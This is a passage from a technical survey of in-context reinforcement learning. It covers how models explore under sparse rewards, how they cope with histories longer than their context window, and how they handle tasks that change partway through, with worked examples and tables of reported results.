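Higher scores don't necessarily mean these models made more use of their history. In the gridworlds, performance stayed roughly constant over the 100-episode tests. The models may have learned within the first few episodes, which is enough for an ideal learner on these tasks, or they may have had better fixed policies. Scrambling the rewards would distinguish these explanations.

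Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, combine value estimates with imitation. Their method first trains a world model to predict rewards and next states from recent experience. Tasks differ in exactly these respects, so accurate prediction requires the world model's summary of that experience, $\beta$, to contain information about the task. A transformer then reads $\beta$ and learns to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to better ones:

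$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a;\beta) - V(s;\beta)}{\lambda}\right) \log \pi(a \mid s;\beta)\right]$$

$Q$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $V$ is a benchmark for that state, set towards the upper end of the recorded actions' values. With $\lambda = 1$, an action valued 1 above the benchmark gets a weight of 2.7, and one valued 1 below it gets 0.37. Liu and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier methods, especially on data from poor policies.

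Both value-based methods need outputs and losses that plain AD does not, and the second also needs the world model. For continuous actions, Tarasov and colleagues found that a value-based method did worse than AD when it had no safeguards against actions missing from the data. Maximising return also doesn't remove the need for balanced tasks, since REINFORCE maximises return and still produced the two-action collapse.

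## Why does exploration stall when rewards are sparse?

Rewards are sparse when most actions, and often whole episodes, earn nothing. Even a model that responds well to rewards must then search for one before it can learn from it. DPT, AD and online meta-RL each have a different weakness in how they train a model to search.

Low returns on a sparse-reward task have three common causes. The agent may never find the reward, it may find the reward but not go back to it, or it may forget where it has already looked. These failures need different remedies, but they can produce similar average returns.

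### Eighty-one goals and one guess per episode

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of 81 cells, and the agent can check one cell per episode. It earns a reward of 1 if that cell is the goal and 0 otherwise.

An agent that remembers its failures never checks a wrong cell twice. Its first success is equally likely to come in any episode from the 1st to the 81st, so it needs (1 + 81)/2 = 41 episodes on average. An agent that forgets its failures chooses among all 81 cells every time, so its chance of finding the goal stays at 1/81 per episode and it needs 81 episodes on average. In 37% of tasks, it still hasn't found the goal after 81 episodes.

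The table compares four agents over 100 episodes. The first two return to the goal in every episode after they find it.

| Agent | Average episodes to first reward | Goals found within 100 episodes | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers failures, returns to the goal | 41 | 100% | 60 |
| Forgets failures, returns to the goal | 81 | 71% | 43 |
| Checks the cells in order, never returns early | 41 | 100% | 1.2 |
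| Repeats one guess forever | Never, for 80 of the 81 goals | 1.2% | 1.2 |

The last two agents have the same average total, but their individual runs differ. The agent that goes through the cells in order finds every goal and earns 1 or 2 on each task, while the agent that repeats its guess earns 100 on one task and nothing on the others.

Researchers can also put a successful episode into the context. An agent that only lacked a reward should then go straight to the goal, while one that can't use rewards will behave as it did before. Expert demonstrations fixed some of Vintix II's weak cold starts, which suggests that those failures came from missing evidence. To detect forgetting, researchers can count how often the agent revisits empty cells before its first reward.

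### Acting on beliefs without planning to test them

DPT explores only because its posterior over tasks is uncertain. This works perfectly in the 81-cell example, because each failure rules out one cell and the model samples from the rest, so it needs 41 episodes on average to find the reward.

If the environment also had a sign that named the goal but gave no reward, an agent that planned ahead would spend the first episode reading it and earn 99 over 100 episodes. A posterior sampler would still earn 60. Whatever the goal is, the optimal action is to go to it, so reading the sign is never the correct label in DPT's training data, and more training can't fix this.

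Posterior sampling can waste steps when it finds no reward. In Darkroom with 20-step episodes, a perfect posterior sampler draws one possible goal, walks there in at most eight moves and waits for the rest of the episode, even if no reward comes. A full search would use those steps to check other cells. Waiting therefore slows the search but doesn't stop it.

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, used a task much like the one with the sign. Four coloured buses each take the agent close to a different goal, and the destinations change from task to task. Touching a map reveals all the destinations. The agent explores for one episode, then must reach a goal quickly in the next.

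In a task where the agent must find out where buses go, the calculated return of an ideal Thompson sampler shows that it explores poorly, even with exact beliefs and the best policy for every task. The sampler acts as if it already knows the destinations, so it rides one bus and has no reason to consult a map. This limitation comes from the decision rule, so a better approximation of posterior sampling would not remove it.

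### Copying a search that rarely succeeds

AD learns to explore by copying its source algorithm. Suppose an untrained source finds a reward in one episode out of 100. If it learns only from its own experience, 82% of its 20-episode histories contain no reward. The source wanders throughout these histories, and a model that predicts them accurately will wander too.

Ma and colleagues encountered this problem in Dark Key-to-Door, their version of Key-to-Door, which has the same 6,561 possible tasks, 50-step episodes and maximum return of 2. Exploration was so hard that they let their source algorithm, a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO, read its last eight observations instead of only the current one.

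They compared AD with DPT and two other models. RAD, their own recurrent version of AD, keeps a compressed memory of older experience. IDT, an in-context version of the Decision Transformer, receives a target return and predicts actions that should achieve it.

RAD did best in Darkroom. In Dark Key-to-Door, it beat AD but lost to DPT and IDT. Ma and colleagues explain that DPT and IDT use optimal actions and target returns, which are usually unavailable, while a far from optimal source algorithm held back AD and RAD.

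This explanation fits the change in ranking. Forgetting was probably also part of AD's problem, since its window held only two Key-to-Door episodes and RAD's longer memory helped. But the longer memory was not enough for RAD to match DPT.

The way the histories were recorded may have made the problem worse. Each PPO learner played 100 copies of a task in parallel and learned from all of them, but each saved history covers only one copy. PPO could therefore learn where the key was from one copy and walk straight to it in another, where it had never found the key. The second history would then show the model the improvement without the discovery that caused it.

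Laskin and colleagues' original AD model played Key-to-Door almost optimally despite the sparse rewards, though it was trained with a different source algorithm and different data.

The policy that collects the data can also leave parts of a room unexplored. *In-context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes ICEE, a model that plays several episodes in a row and keeps the earlier ones in its context. In the gridworld tests, ICEE solved new games more efficiently than two versions of AD. One of these, AD-sorted, learned from data that did not come from a reinforcement learning algorithm. AD-sorted copied the collecting policy's behaviour at each stage, including how random it was, and solved the games by the end of the sequence.

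In a Dark Room test with a biased collecting policy, ICEE clearly outperformed a variant called ICEE-biased. According to the paper, ICEE overcame the bias and stayed uncertain enough about its actions to explore the right-hand side of the room. In another environment, the two did about equally well.

### Learning to search and to use the results

Online meta-RL trains on the total reward over many episodes, so it can in principle discover any search strategy, including reading a sign. But the agent has to learn to collect information and to use it at the same time. Collecting information doesn't increase the reward until the agent can use it, and the agent can't learn to use information it never collects.

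Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit with $A$ actions and two one-step episodes. In the first episode, one action reveals the task's identity and the others reveal nothing. In the second, one action gives a reward of 1, and the task's identity determines which action that is.

An untrained agent that learns the task's identity doesn't yet know which action to take, so it usually earns nothing. It then gives the action that revealed the identity a low value and stops choosing it, except at random. If the agent has $A$ actions and a fraction $\epsilon$ of its choices are random, it reveals the identity about once in $A/\epsilon$ attempts, or once in 80 with eight actions and 10% random choices. Each time, it learns about only one of the possible tasks.

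DREAM trains exploring and earning rewards separately. During training, every task has an identity number, and a network turns this number into a code $z$. One policy receives $z$ and learns to earn rewards, so it can practise before any policy has learned to explore. A penalty on the information in $z$ removes details that don't help, such as the colour of a wall.

Another policy learns to explore, and its reward is the information it gains about $z$:

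$$r_t = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log \frac{q(z \mid h_{t+1})}{q(z \mid h_t)}\right] - c$$

Here $h_t$ is the exploration history, $q$ is a network that predicts $z$ from it, and $c$ is a small penalty per step. In the 81-cell example, reading the sign raises the probability of the true goal from 1/81 to 1, which adds $\log 81 \approx 4.4$ to the reward. Ruling out one wrong cell adds only $\log(81/80) \approx 0.012$. The exploring policy is therefore strongly rewarded for reading the sign, even if the other policy still plays badly. At test time, DREAM has no identity number and uses $q$ to produce $z$ from the exploration history.

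DREAM learned to read the map, while IMPORT and a variant of RL² earned no more reward than an agent that never explored. In another version, with useless grey buses as distractions, DREAM trained on 24 of 576 possible tasks and explored optimally on the rest. DREAM also learned to walk around a barrier in a 3D room to read a sign that gave the colour of the correct object. The end-to-end methods never learned to read the sign and stayed away from the objects, because touching the wrong one carried a penalty of 1.

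These results support the explanation well, since separating the two skills fixed the problem. But DREAM requires the identity of each training task, and its objective doesn't count rewards earned during exploration, which matter in many real tasks.

### When exploring costs reward now

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) studies tasks where exploring lowers the immediate reward. One is a ten-armed bandit in which arm 1 always pays 0.5. The other nine arms pay noisy rewards whose means are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent has 100 pulls.

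Always choosing arm 1 earns 50. The best of the other arms pays about 1.5 on average, so finding it is worthwhile, but only for an agent that then keeps pulling it. Suppose one pull of each unknown arm were enough to identify the best. This would cost nine pulls that earn nothing on average and leave 91. If the agent then chose the best arm a fraction $q$ of the time and otherwise earned nothing, it would beat arm 1 only if

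$$91 \times 1.5 \times q > 50$$

so $q$ has to exceed about 37%. An untrained network that spreads its choices evenly has a $q$ of 10%. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward, and training teaches it to stop exploring before it has learned to exploit what it finds.

In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only arm 1 and earned exactly 50. The five runs averaged 56.1, so the remaining run earned about 80, which shows that RL² can sometimes escape the trap. When Norman and Clune lowered arm 1's payoff from 0.5 to 0, RL² earned 117.9, more than double its earlier average, because exploring no longer meant giving up a safe reward. This also explains how RL² did so well on Duan and colleagues' ten-armed bandits, where no arm was a safe choice from the start.

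First-Explore trains two policies that share most of one network. The exploring policy learns from the episodes in which it helped the exploiting policy beat its best return so far. The exploiting policy learns from its own episodes that matched or beat that return. After training, Norman and Clune test different numbers of exploring episodes and keep the number that yields the highest total reward.

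The experiments also included two kinds of navigation task. A Dark Treasure Room has eight hidden objects, and the agent plays ten episodes of nine steps. In the version where exploring lowers reward at first, each object's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −4 and 2. A first visit gives −1 on average, but a third of the objects are positive, with an average value of 1. Visiting a new object and returning $n$ times if it is positive gives $-1 + n/3$ on average, so exploring increases total reward only if the agent can return more than three times. In Ray Maze, each goal gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise.

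The table gives average total rewards. VariBAD is a meta-RL method that maintains explicit beliefs about the task. HyperX adds a bonus for visiting new states and shrinks it to zero during training.

| Method | Bandit, free exploration | Bandit, costly exploration | Treasure Room, free exploration | Treasure Room, costly exploration | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 128.4 | 127.7 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
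| RL² | 117.9 | 56.1 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not reported | not reported | 9.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not reported | not reported | 7.5 | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 122.7 | 123.3 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still in the version of the Treasure Room where exploring can reduce reward. In Ray Maze, where the best possible score is about 0.64, they learned to spin on the spot. Training HyperX for ten times as long in the Treasure Room didn't help.

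Thompson sampling did well on the costly bandit, so a model that imitated it accurately would avoid the trap. The model wouldn't have to learn on its own that exploring leads to higher reward.

First-Explore has its own weaknesses. The exploring policy is trained only to improve the next exploiting episode, so it won't gather information that becomes useful after further exploration. Its training also doesn't count the rewards lost while exploring, which Norman and Clune warn could be dangerous for a robot in a real kitchen. First-Explore also switches to exploiting after a fixed number of episodes, even if it hasn't found anything.

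### Long mazes with a single reward

Remembering failures gets harder as episodes get longer. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested this in PointMaze, a 7-by-7 maze where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The shortest route from start to goal takes at least ten steps, and each trial has ten episodes of up to 500 steps. They trained on 100 combinations of start and goal and tested on 24 others.

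METTA has two kinds of memory. Within an episode, it records experience in a small network whose weights change at every step and reset when the next episode begins. At the end of each episode, it stores a summary vector, and in later episodes it can retrieve information from all the earlier summaries. The policy's weights stay fixed during testing, but because the memory network's weights change, METTA is a borderline case of in-context learning.

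The table compares it with two transformer-based methods, ECET and TrMRL. Coverage is the fraction of the maze visited. Overlap is the number of cells visited in both of two consecutive episodes, divided by the number visited in either. The last column follows from the average episode length, because an episode that misses the goal lasts 500 steps.

| Method | Coverage | Overlap | Average steps per episode | Episodes that reached the goal |
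|---|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 195 | at least 61% |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427 | at least 14% |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373 | at least 25% |

TrMRL's overlap of 1.000 means that it visited the same cells in every episode of a trial. It reached some goals, presumably because they lay on its route, but it didn't search elsewhere after a failure. Najar and colleagues say TrMRL makes little use of earlier episodes because it is difficult to scale to long histories.

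An agent that has found the goal should repeat its route, so high overlap isn't always bad. The overall figure combines this repetition with repeated failures. Overlap between failed episodes alone would be a better test of forgetting.

When the summaries of earlier episodes were removed from METTA, its success on the test mazes stayed near zero for about the first 500,000 training steps, while the versions with summaries began improving much sooner. Switching off the changes to the memory network also greatly reduced success, even though the summaries were still available. METTA therefore needed both a memory of earlier episodes and a way to track its search within the current one.

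The memory network mattered less when the agent could observe the goal. Switching off the network's updates made little difference on ML10, a set of robot-arm tasks that includes the goal's coordinates in the observation. On a pushing task with a hidden goal, the version without updates improved over 25 episodes but never performed as well as the version with them.

### Language models that try again

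In 2024, several groups, including Krishnamurthy and colleagues, found that language models explored unreliably in bandits. Song and colleagues note that the models in this line of work often needed artificial help and still trailed standard algorithms. Those models are now several generations old, and researchers have since found ways to improve exploration through prompts and training.

One version of Song and colleagues' prompting method alternates between asking for an answer unlike any earlier one and asking for the best answer given the highest-scoring attempts. This separates exploring from exploiting, much as First-Explore does, but without training.

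ORBIT, the method in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, uses reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model that plays three episodes of the same task in a row, with the full record in its context. The training tasks are rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The reward is the number of episodes the model wins, from 0 to 3.

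For each task, the model plays four separate runs, and training reinforces each run according to its advantage:

$$\text{advantage of run } k = R_k - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} R_j$$

If $R_k$, the number of wins in run $k$, is zero for all four runs, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. If each run had a 5% chance of containing any win, all four would be winless 81% of the time. Sparse rewards can therefore stall training as well as testing. A pretrained language model helps because it already wins sometimes.

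The tests used 256 mazes and 256 games of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, neither of which was in the training set. The table compares ORBIT with the original model and with a model trained by reinforcement learning on single episodes. The last two columns show how many new states the model visited after failing every earlier episode.

| Model | Maze wins, episode 3 | Mastermind wins, episode 3 | New states in episode 2 | New states in episode 3 |
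|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 27% | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Single-episode training | 45% | 21% | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% | 4.69 | 1.48 |

Learning across episodes explains only a small part of the increase in new states, because most of it also appeared with single-episode training. The comparison is also inexact, because a stronger model fails on fewer and probably harder tasks. ORBIT's clearest advantage is in Mastermind, where the model has only three guesses per episode. By episode 3, most of the model's evidence comes from earlier episodes, so the increase from 21% to 59% suggests that ORBIT mainly learned to use what it had already found.

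A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2's average success on the two games. All these tests stopped after three episodes because the full record had to fit within the models' limit of 32,768 tokens.

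## What happens when the interaction outgrows the context window?

Any agent that keeps acting eventually reaches a context limit like the one that stopped ORBIT's tests after three episodes. The usual response is to drop the oldest experience. A longer window helps if the agent is forgetting something it needs, but long runs can also go wrong for other reasons.

### Why windows are short

Reinforcement learning programs learn slowly, so their learning histories are long. In one of Laskin and colleagues' Key-to-Door experiments, each history had 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps, for a total of up to 100,000 steps. A transformer reads its input as units called tokens. AD uses three tokens per step, for the observation, the action and the reward, so each of these histories has up to 300,000 tokens. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025)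 reports that other histories run to millions of steps.

A transformer's attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones, so $n$ tokens require about $n^2/2$ comparisons. Four Key-to-Door episodes have 600 tokens and require 180,000 comparisons. The whole history is 500 times as long and requires 250,000 times as many comparisons, or 45 billion. AD therefore reads only a sliding window of the most recent steps, dropping the oldest step when a new one enters.

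In Laskin and colleagues' 2022 experiments, in-context learning began to appear when the context window held about one episode, but near-optimal play needed a window of two to four. A one-episode window allows some learning because, early in a new episode, it still contains most of the previous episode.

This result came from a small gridworld. Beaussant and Mounsif tested several context lengths on four simulated robots and found that the best length varied by task. A cheetah-like robot that had to discover its target speed learned effectively only when the context held the entire shortened learning history, roughly 50,000 steps judging by the settings they list. A shorter context worked better for a simple two-jointed arm reaching for a hidden target.

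### Skipping episodes

A common workaround is to shorten the histories by training on only every $k$th episode. This divides the length of a history by $k$ and the number of comparisons by $k^2$. Laskin and colleagues used $k = 10$, and Beaussant and Mounsif used values from 4 to 10.

Beaussant and Mounsif warn that if $k$ is too large, the histories become so sparse that in-context learning is unstable. If $k$ is too small, training takes more compute and the model may learn more slowly at test time.

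Skipping episodes can also leave out the discovery that caused a change in behavior. Suppose the source algorithm first finds the key in episode 14 and soon starts heading straight for it. With $k = 10$, the model sees the agent wander in episode 10 and walk to the key in episode 20, but it doesn't see the discovery in between. Nine out of ten such discoveries would fall in skipped episodes.

Even after skipping, the Key-to-Door history has 10,000 steps, 50 times as many as a four-episode window. Skipping saves no space at test time, because the agent has to play every episode itself.

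### What a sliding window forgets

A sliding window does little harm when the agent's behaviour keeps producing the evidence it needs. For example, once an agent has found the goal in Darkroom, it returns there in every episode, so the window always contains a recent reward.

Failures don't renew themselves in this way. In the earlier example with 81 possible goals, remembering every failure cut the average search from 81 episodes to 41. An agent that remembers only its last three guesses needs 78, which is hardly better than no memory. Even remembering the last 40 guesses leaves the average at 51.

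### Evidence that is present but doesn't help

A model that performs poorly in a long run may be failing to use evidence that is still in its window, rather than forgetting it. *ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent to find objects in unfamiliar houses, with several episodes in its context. After 157 million steps of training, its success rate didn't improve from one episode to the next. Between 262 million and 367 million steps, success in the first episode rose by only 2 percentage points, but success after 15 episodes rose by 10. The agent was learning to use evidence that was already available in its context.

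The input may also be longer than any in the model's training data. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in SafeDarkRoom, a version of Darkroom that also measures a safety cost. It compares a model trained on 300-step sequences (about ten episodes) with one trained on 1,500-step sequences (about 50 episodes). Both then played 50 episodes with a 1,500-step context window.

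| Training length | Return, episode 10 | Return, episode 50 | Cost, episode 10 | Cost, episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 0.834 | 0.532 | 1.148 | 4.664 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.751 | 0.980 | 2.384 | 0.617 |

The 300-step model was ahead at episode 10 but then got worse. Both models had windows of the same length, so missing evidence can't explain the difference.

One possible cause is that attention gets spread too thinly. Attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose one useful token has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0. The useful token then gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of any other. Among 300 tokens it receives 33% of the weight, but among 1,500 it receives only 9%. A model trained on short inputs may never have learned to make the useful token stand out enough.

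These faults call for different remedies, and changing the context can tell them apart.

| Fault | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence has left the window | Put the lost episode back, and play recovers | A longer window or another form of memory |
| The evidence is present but unused | Remove it, and play stays the same | Different training data, more training or a different network |
| The input is longer than in training | Cut it to the training length but keep the key evidence, and play recovers | Training on longer histories, or a memory of fixed size |

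### A bandit with an interruption

*Delayed-Bandit*, a test by Ma and colleagues, distinguishes forgetting from difficulty with long inputs. The agent pulls a bandit's arms 50 times, goes through a series of irrelevant steps, and then pulls the same bandit's arms 50 more times. During the irrelevant steps, actions are random, rewards are zero, and a special observation marks each step so the model can tell it from a real pull. Each arm's mean reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and individual rewards vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3.

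The source algorithm was UCB, which tries each arm once and then picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_a}}$$

$\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far, and $N_a$ is the number of times UCB has pulled it. The second term favours arms that UCB has rarely pulled. After the interruption, UCB resumes with the same averages and counts.

Ma and colleagues ran UCB on 1,000 training bandits and inserted 50 useless steps into each history. They trained three models on these histories and tested them on 100 new bandits, with delays of 0, 50, 100 and 200 steps:

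- **Short-window AD** reads the last 50 steps.
- **Long-window AD** reads up to 300 steps, enough for the entire run even at the longest delay.
- **Recurrent AD (RAD)** reads up to 50 recent steps and a compressed memory of older ones.

With no delay, all three imitated UCB well, so a 50-step window was enough for 100 uninterrupted pulls. This was presumably because the model kept pulling the good arms, which kept recent evidence about them in the window.

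After a delay of 50 steps, the short window contained only useless steps, so the model had to explore the arms again. Long-window AD and RAD retained the earlier pulls, and RAD had the lower regret. With delays of 100 and 200 steps, long-window AD performed much worse, while RAD still matched UCB.

At these delays, the early pulls were still in long-window AD's window. Its poor performance probably comes from how it represents position. It adds a learned vector to each token to indicate its place in the input, but the training runs had only 150 steps, or 450 tokens. If the model counts positions from the start of the run, all the pulls after a 100-step delay occupy positions 451 to 600, whose vectors were never trained. A transformer that encodes position differently might do better, so this result doesn't show that long windows in general handle longer delays badly.

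### How recurrent AD compresses its history

RAD stores its older experience in $z$, a fixed number of learned vectors (15 in the bandit). Recent steps stay in a working memory in full. When the working memory reaches its limit of 50 steps, a separate transformer reads it together with $z$ and produces a candidate replacement $c$. RAD then updates its long-term memory by

$$z \leftarrow (1-g)\odot z + g \odot (c+\delta)$$

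$$g = \sigma(W_g[z,c]+b_g), \qquad \delta = \tanh(W_\delta[z,c]+b_\delta)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the vectors are multiplied element by element. $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\delta$ is a small correction to the candidate. The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1. Where it is 0, the old memory stays unchanged, and where it is 1, the candidate replaces it. The first compression skips this formula because there is no old memory to preserve.

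After each compression, the model keeps the last five steps in full and clears the rest of the working memory, so it compresses again 45 steps later. In *Delayed-Bandit*, the first compression comes right after the 50th pull. A 200-step delay causes four more compressions before the pulls resume, and each must preserve the old contents. If $g$ were 0.5 every time, only a sixteenth of the original memory would survive directly, although the compressor can also copy information from $z$ into $c$.

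In the first of two training stages, the compressor learns to produce vectors from which another network can reconstruct the original steps. In the second, the whole system learns to predict the source algorithm's actions, which trains the compressor to keep the information useful for that prediction. Ma and colleagues name training stability as a key limitation, because the error signal must pass back through repeated compressions. On the bandit, RAD needed about 60,000 training updates to reach its best performance, while long-window AD overtook short-window AD after 25,000 to 30,000.

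A bandit history is easy to compress because only the number of pulls and the rewards for each arm matter, and the useless steps are clearly marked. In Key-to-Door, which was harder, RAD used 60 memory vectors and reduced the computation per action by 58% compared with AD. The reduction was 81% in Darkroom and 93% on robot-arm tasks.

Compression can also make an agent less reliable. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) studies language-model agents that repeatedly compress their text history. With smaller compression windows, the agents solved fewer tasks on average and took more steps than agents with the full history. The share of tasks they solved in all three attempts fell faster than the share they solved at least once, so they could often still solve a task, but not consistently.

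### Memory in a running state

State-space models compress their history at every step instead of waiting for a window to fill. The core of such a model is

$$x_n = \bar{A}x_{n-1} + \bar{B}u_n$$

where $u_n$ is the new input, $x_n$ is a state of fixed size, and $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ are learned. Each step takes the same time and memory however long the run has been. How long an input lasts depends on $\bar{A}$. If the state were a single number and $\bar{A}$ were 0.99, only 0.004% of an input's effect would remain after 1,000 steps. With $\bar{A} = 0.9999$, 90% would remain.

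*Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Schroecker and colleagues, 2023) adapts a state-space model called S5 to reinforcement learning. Training data often contains several runs in one sequence, so the paper adds a mechanism that resets the state between runs while keeping S5's fast parallel training. The test was a cart-pole task with scrambled observations and actions and no information about speed. The model trained on 16 attempts per task and was tested on 32. S5 kept performing well after the 16th attempt, while a GRU, an older kind of recurrent network, appeared to have overfitted to the training length.

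Beaussant and Mounsif used AD to train Mamba, a later state-space model whose updates depend on the input, so it can store one observation and ignore another. They compared it with a transformer of similar size. Mamba did better on all four robot tasks, slightly on two and clearly on the other two, which were pushing an object and running on four legs in a hidden direction. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because they chose the best context length for each model and also found Mamba easier to train.

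### Looking up old experience

Another approach stores the history outside the model and retrieves small parts of it. Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, built a model that reads its last 50 steps and searches the store for similar stretches of experience. Each stored stretch also includes what happened next. At test time, the search ranks a stretch by

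$$\text{score} = \text{similarity to the present} + \alpha \times \text{return of its episode}$$

after rescaling both terms to lie between 0 and 1. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the return matters.

In Darkroom rooms of 100, 400 and 800 cells, the retrieval model achieved higher returns after 40 episodes than AD and DPT, whose contexts covered two whole episodes, but it was near-optimal only in the smallest room. In 15-by-15 mazes with episodes of up to 400 steps, it was the only method that improved over 30 episodes. It reached a reward of about 0.4 on new mazes, compared with 0.65 on training mazes.

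Retrieval keeps every finished episode, but the model receives only what the search retrieves. Ranking by return favours successful episodes, so a record of empty cells may stay unused. The model also stores an episode only after it ends, so in an 800-step episode it cannot use anything older than 50 steps until the next episode.

Neither retrieval nor any other method improved in context on held-out tasks in Meta-World, DMControl (another set of simulated robots) or Procgen's video games, although retrieval did raise average scores there. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the training tasks were too few for such complex environments, and that models trained to predict the next action can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. They also point out that the environments were fully observable, which reduces the need for memory. Lu and colleagues' S5 model likewise failed on an unfamiliar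 pendulum task despite its long memory.

### Training on very long contexts

Elawady and colleagues' ReLIC keeps the entire history and trains a transformer on it by online reinforcement learning. It updates its policy many times during a run, whereas standard training would collect a full run before each update and so update rarely. In a 4,096-step run, ReLIC updates every 256 steps, training on the latest 256 actions with everything earlier as context. The final update trains on all 4,096 actions. In a set of smaller houses, training with these partial updates led to a 25-percentage-point rise in success over a run, compared with 5 points without them.

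ReLIC also adds a learned dummy entry to each attention layer. Attention weights must add up to 1, so an ordinary layer has to put weight on entries in the history even when none are relevant. The dummy entry can absorb that weight. With it, the agent reached 90% success in the smaller houses after 200 million training steps, compared with less than 40% for an ordinary transformer.

In the main test, the agent had up to 500 steps to find a small object in an unfamiliar house and started each episode in a new place. ReLIC's success rate rose from 23% to 43% after 15 episodes. RL² and Transformer-XL, which carries a limited memory forward from earlier segments, started at about 10% and didn't improve. Transformer-XL's memory reached back about 1,024 steps, or at least two full episodes, so forgetting alone doesn't explain why it didn't improve.

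### How far beyond the training length?

The table compares what each method keeps and how far researchers ran it beyond the length it was trained on.

| Method | Keeps | Loses | Test length relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD with a sliding window | Recent steps in full | Everything older | 1.3 and 2 times in *Delayed-Bandit*, much worse at both |
| Recurrent AD | Recent steps in full, a summary of the rest | Details missing from the summary | 2 times, still matches UCB |
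| State-space model (S5) | A running summary | Exact records of past steps | 2 times, still performs well |
| Retrieval | All finished episodes | Whatever the search misses | Not comparable, since the input doesn't grow |
| ReLIC | Every step | Nothing until the context is full, but at a high computing cost | 8 times, with small further gains |

ReLIC comes closest to showing continued learning. Elawady and colleagues took a model trained on about 4,000 steps and ran it for 32,000 steps, or 80 episodes. Its success rate was above 50% after 20 episodes and above 55% after 80. Its position encoding probably helped. It numbers the steps within each episode separately, so the numbers never exceed 500 however long the run, a protection that long-window AD lacked.

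Most of ReLIC's improvement still came early. Episodes averaged 400 steps, so it had used about 8,000 steps by episode 20, and the next 24,000 steps added only around 5 percentage points. Another version kept improving over 175 episodes, but it had trained on contexts of 64,000 steps, so the whole test was within its training length. OmniRL likewise needed a training stage with 512,000-step histories after its loss began to rise on long inputs.

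None of these experiments shows large gains that continue far beyond the training length. Many of the tasks couldn't have shown them, because an agent has nothing left to learn once it knows the best arm or the way to the goal. A convincing test would need a task that still rewards learning after thousands of episodes. It would also need to check how the agent uses such a long history, since a longer memory keeps outdated evidence and the agent's own mistakes as well as useful information.

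## What happens when the task changes partway through?

A longer memory helps only while the evidence in it still applies to the current task. For example, if the goal in Darkroom moves to another cell after an agent has played 30 episodes, all the evidence in the agent's history is for the old cell.

Run and Ding, whose July 2026 survey covers this problem, call a piece of context valid if the agent decides better with it than without it. They define the value of an item $c$ in the context $C_t$ as

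$$\nu_t(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_t(s_t,a_t \mid C_t) - Q_t(s_t,a_t \mid C_t \setminus \{c\})\,\big]$$

$Q_t$ is the future reward the agent can expect under the rules at step $t$. When the rules change, an item's value can turn from positive to negative, and back again if the old rules return. An item's age and the reward it once earned are therefore not enough to tell whether it is still useful.

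Different changes spoil different parts of a history:

- **Rewards.** The goal moves. The agent's record of the room is still right, but its record of where the reward was is wrong.
- **Dynamics.** A wall appears. The goal is still where it was, but the old route no longer leads there.
- **Meaning of actions.** "Left" and "right" trade places. The room and the goal are the same, but the recorded actions no longer have their old effects.

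A model trained only on fixed tasks never has to recognize that the task has changed. In DPT's training data, all the interactions in a dataset come from one task, so the model learns a posterior that assigns no probability to a change of task. An AD model copies its source algorithm, so if that algorithm averages all its past rewards, the model will too.

### A bandit whose arms swap

In a two-armed bandit, arm A pays 1 with probability 0.8 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.2. The probabilities swap after 100 pulls. On nine pulls out of ten, the learner chooses the arm with the higher average payoff so far, and on the tenth it tries the other arm. The calculation assumes each pull pays its arm's expected value.

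First consider a learner that averages its whole history. When the swap comes, it has 72 rewards from 90 pulls of A and 2 from 10 pulls of B. After $n$ more pulls, its estimates are

$$\hat\mu_A = \frac{72 + 0.18n}{90 + 0.9n}, \qquad \hat\mu_B = \frac{2 + 0.08n}{10 + 0.1n}$$

The two estimates meet at $n = 100$, when both equal 0.5. The learner needs as many pulls to correct its estimates as it spent forming them, so a swap after 1,000 pulls would take another 1,000 to overcome. Without the trial pulls of B, the estimates would never cross, because A's average would fall towards 0.2 without reaching it, while B's would stay at the 0.2 it earned before the swap.

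A learner that uses only its last 20 pulls changes its preference 10 pulls after a swap, no matter when the swap happens. However, its estimates are noisier because its window holds only two pulls of the arm that looks worse. Even when nothing has changed, there is about a 4% chance that both of those pulls are rewarded, and the learner then usually prefers the wrong arm.

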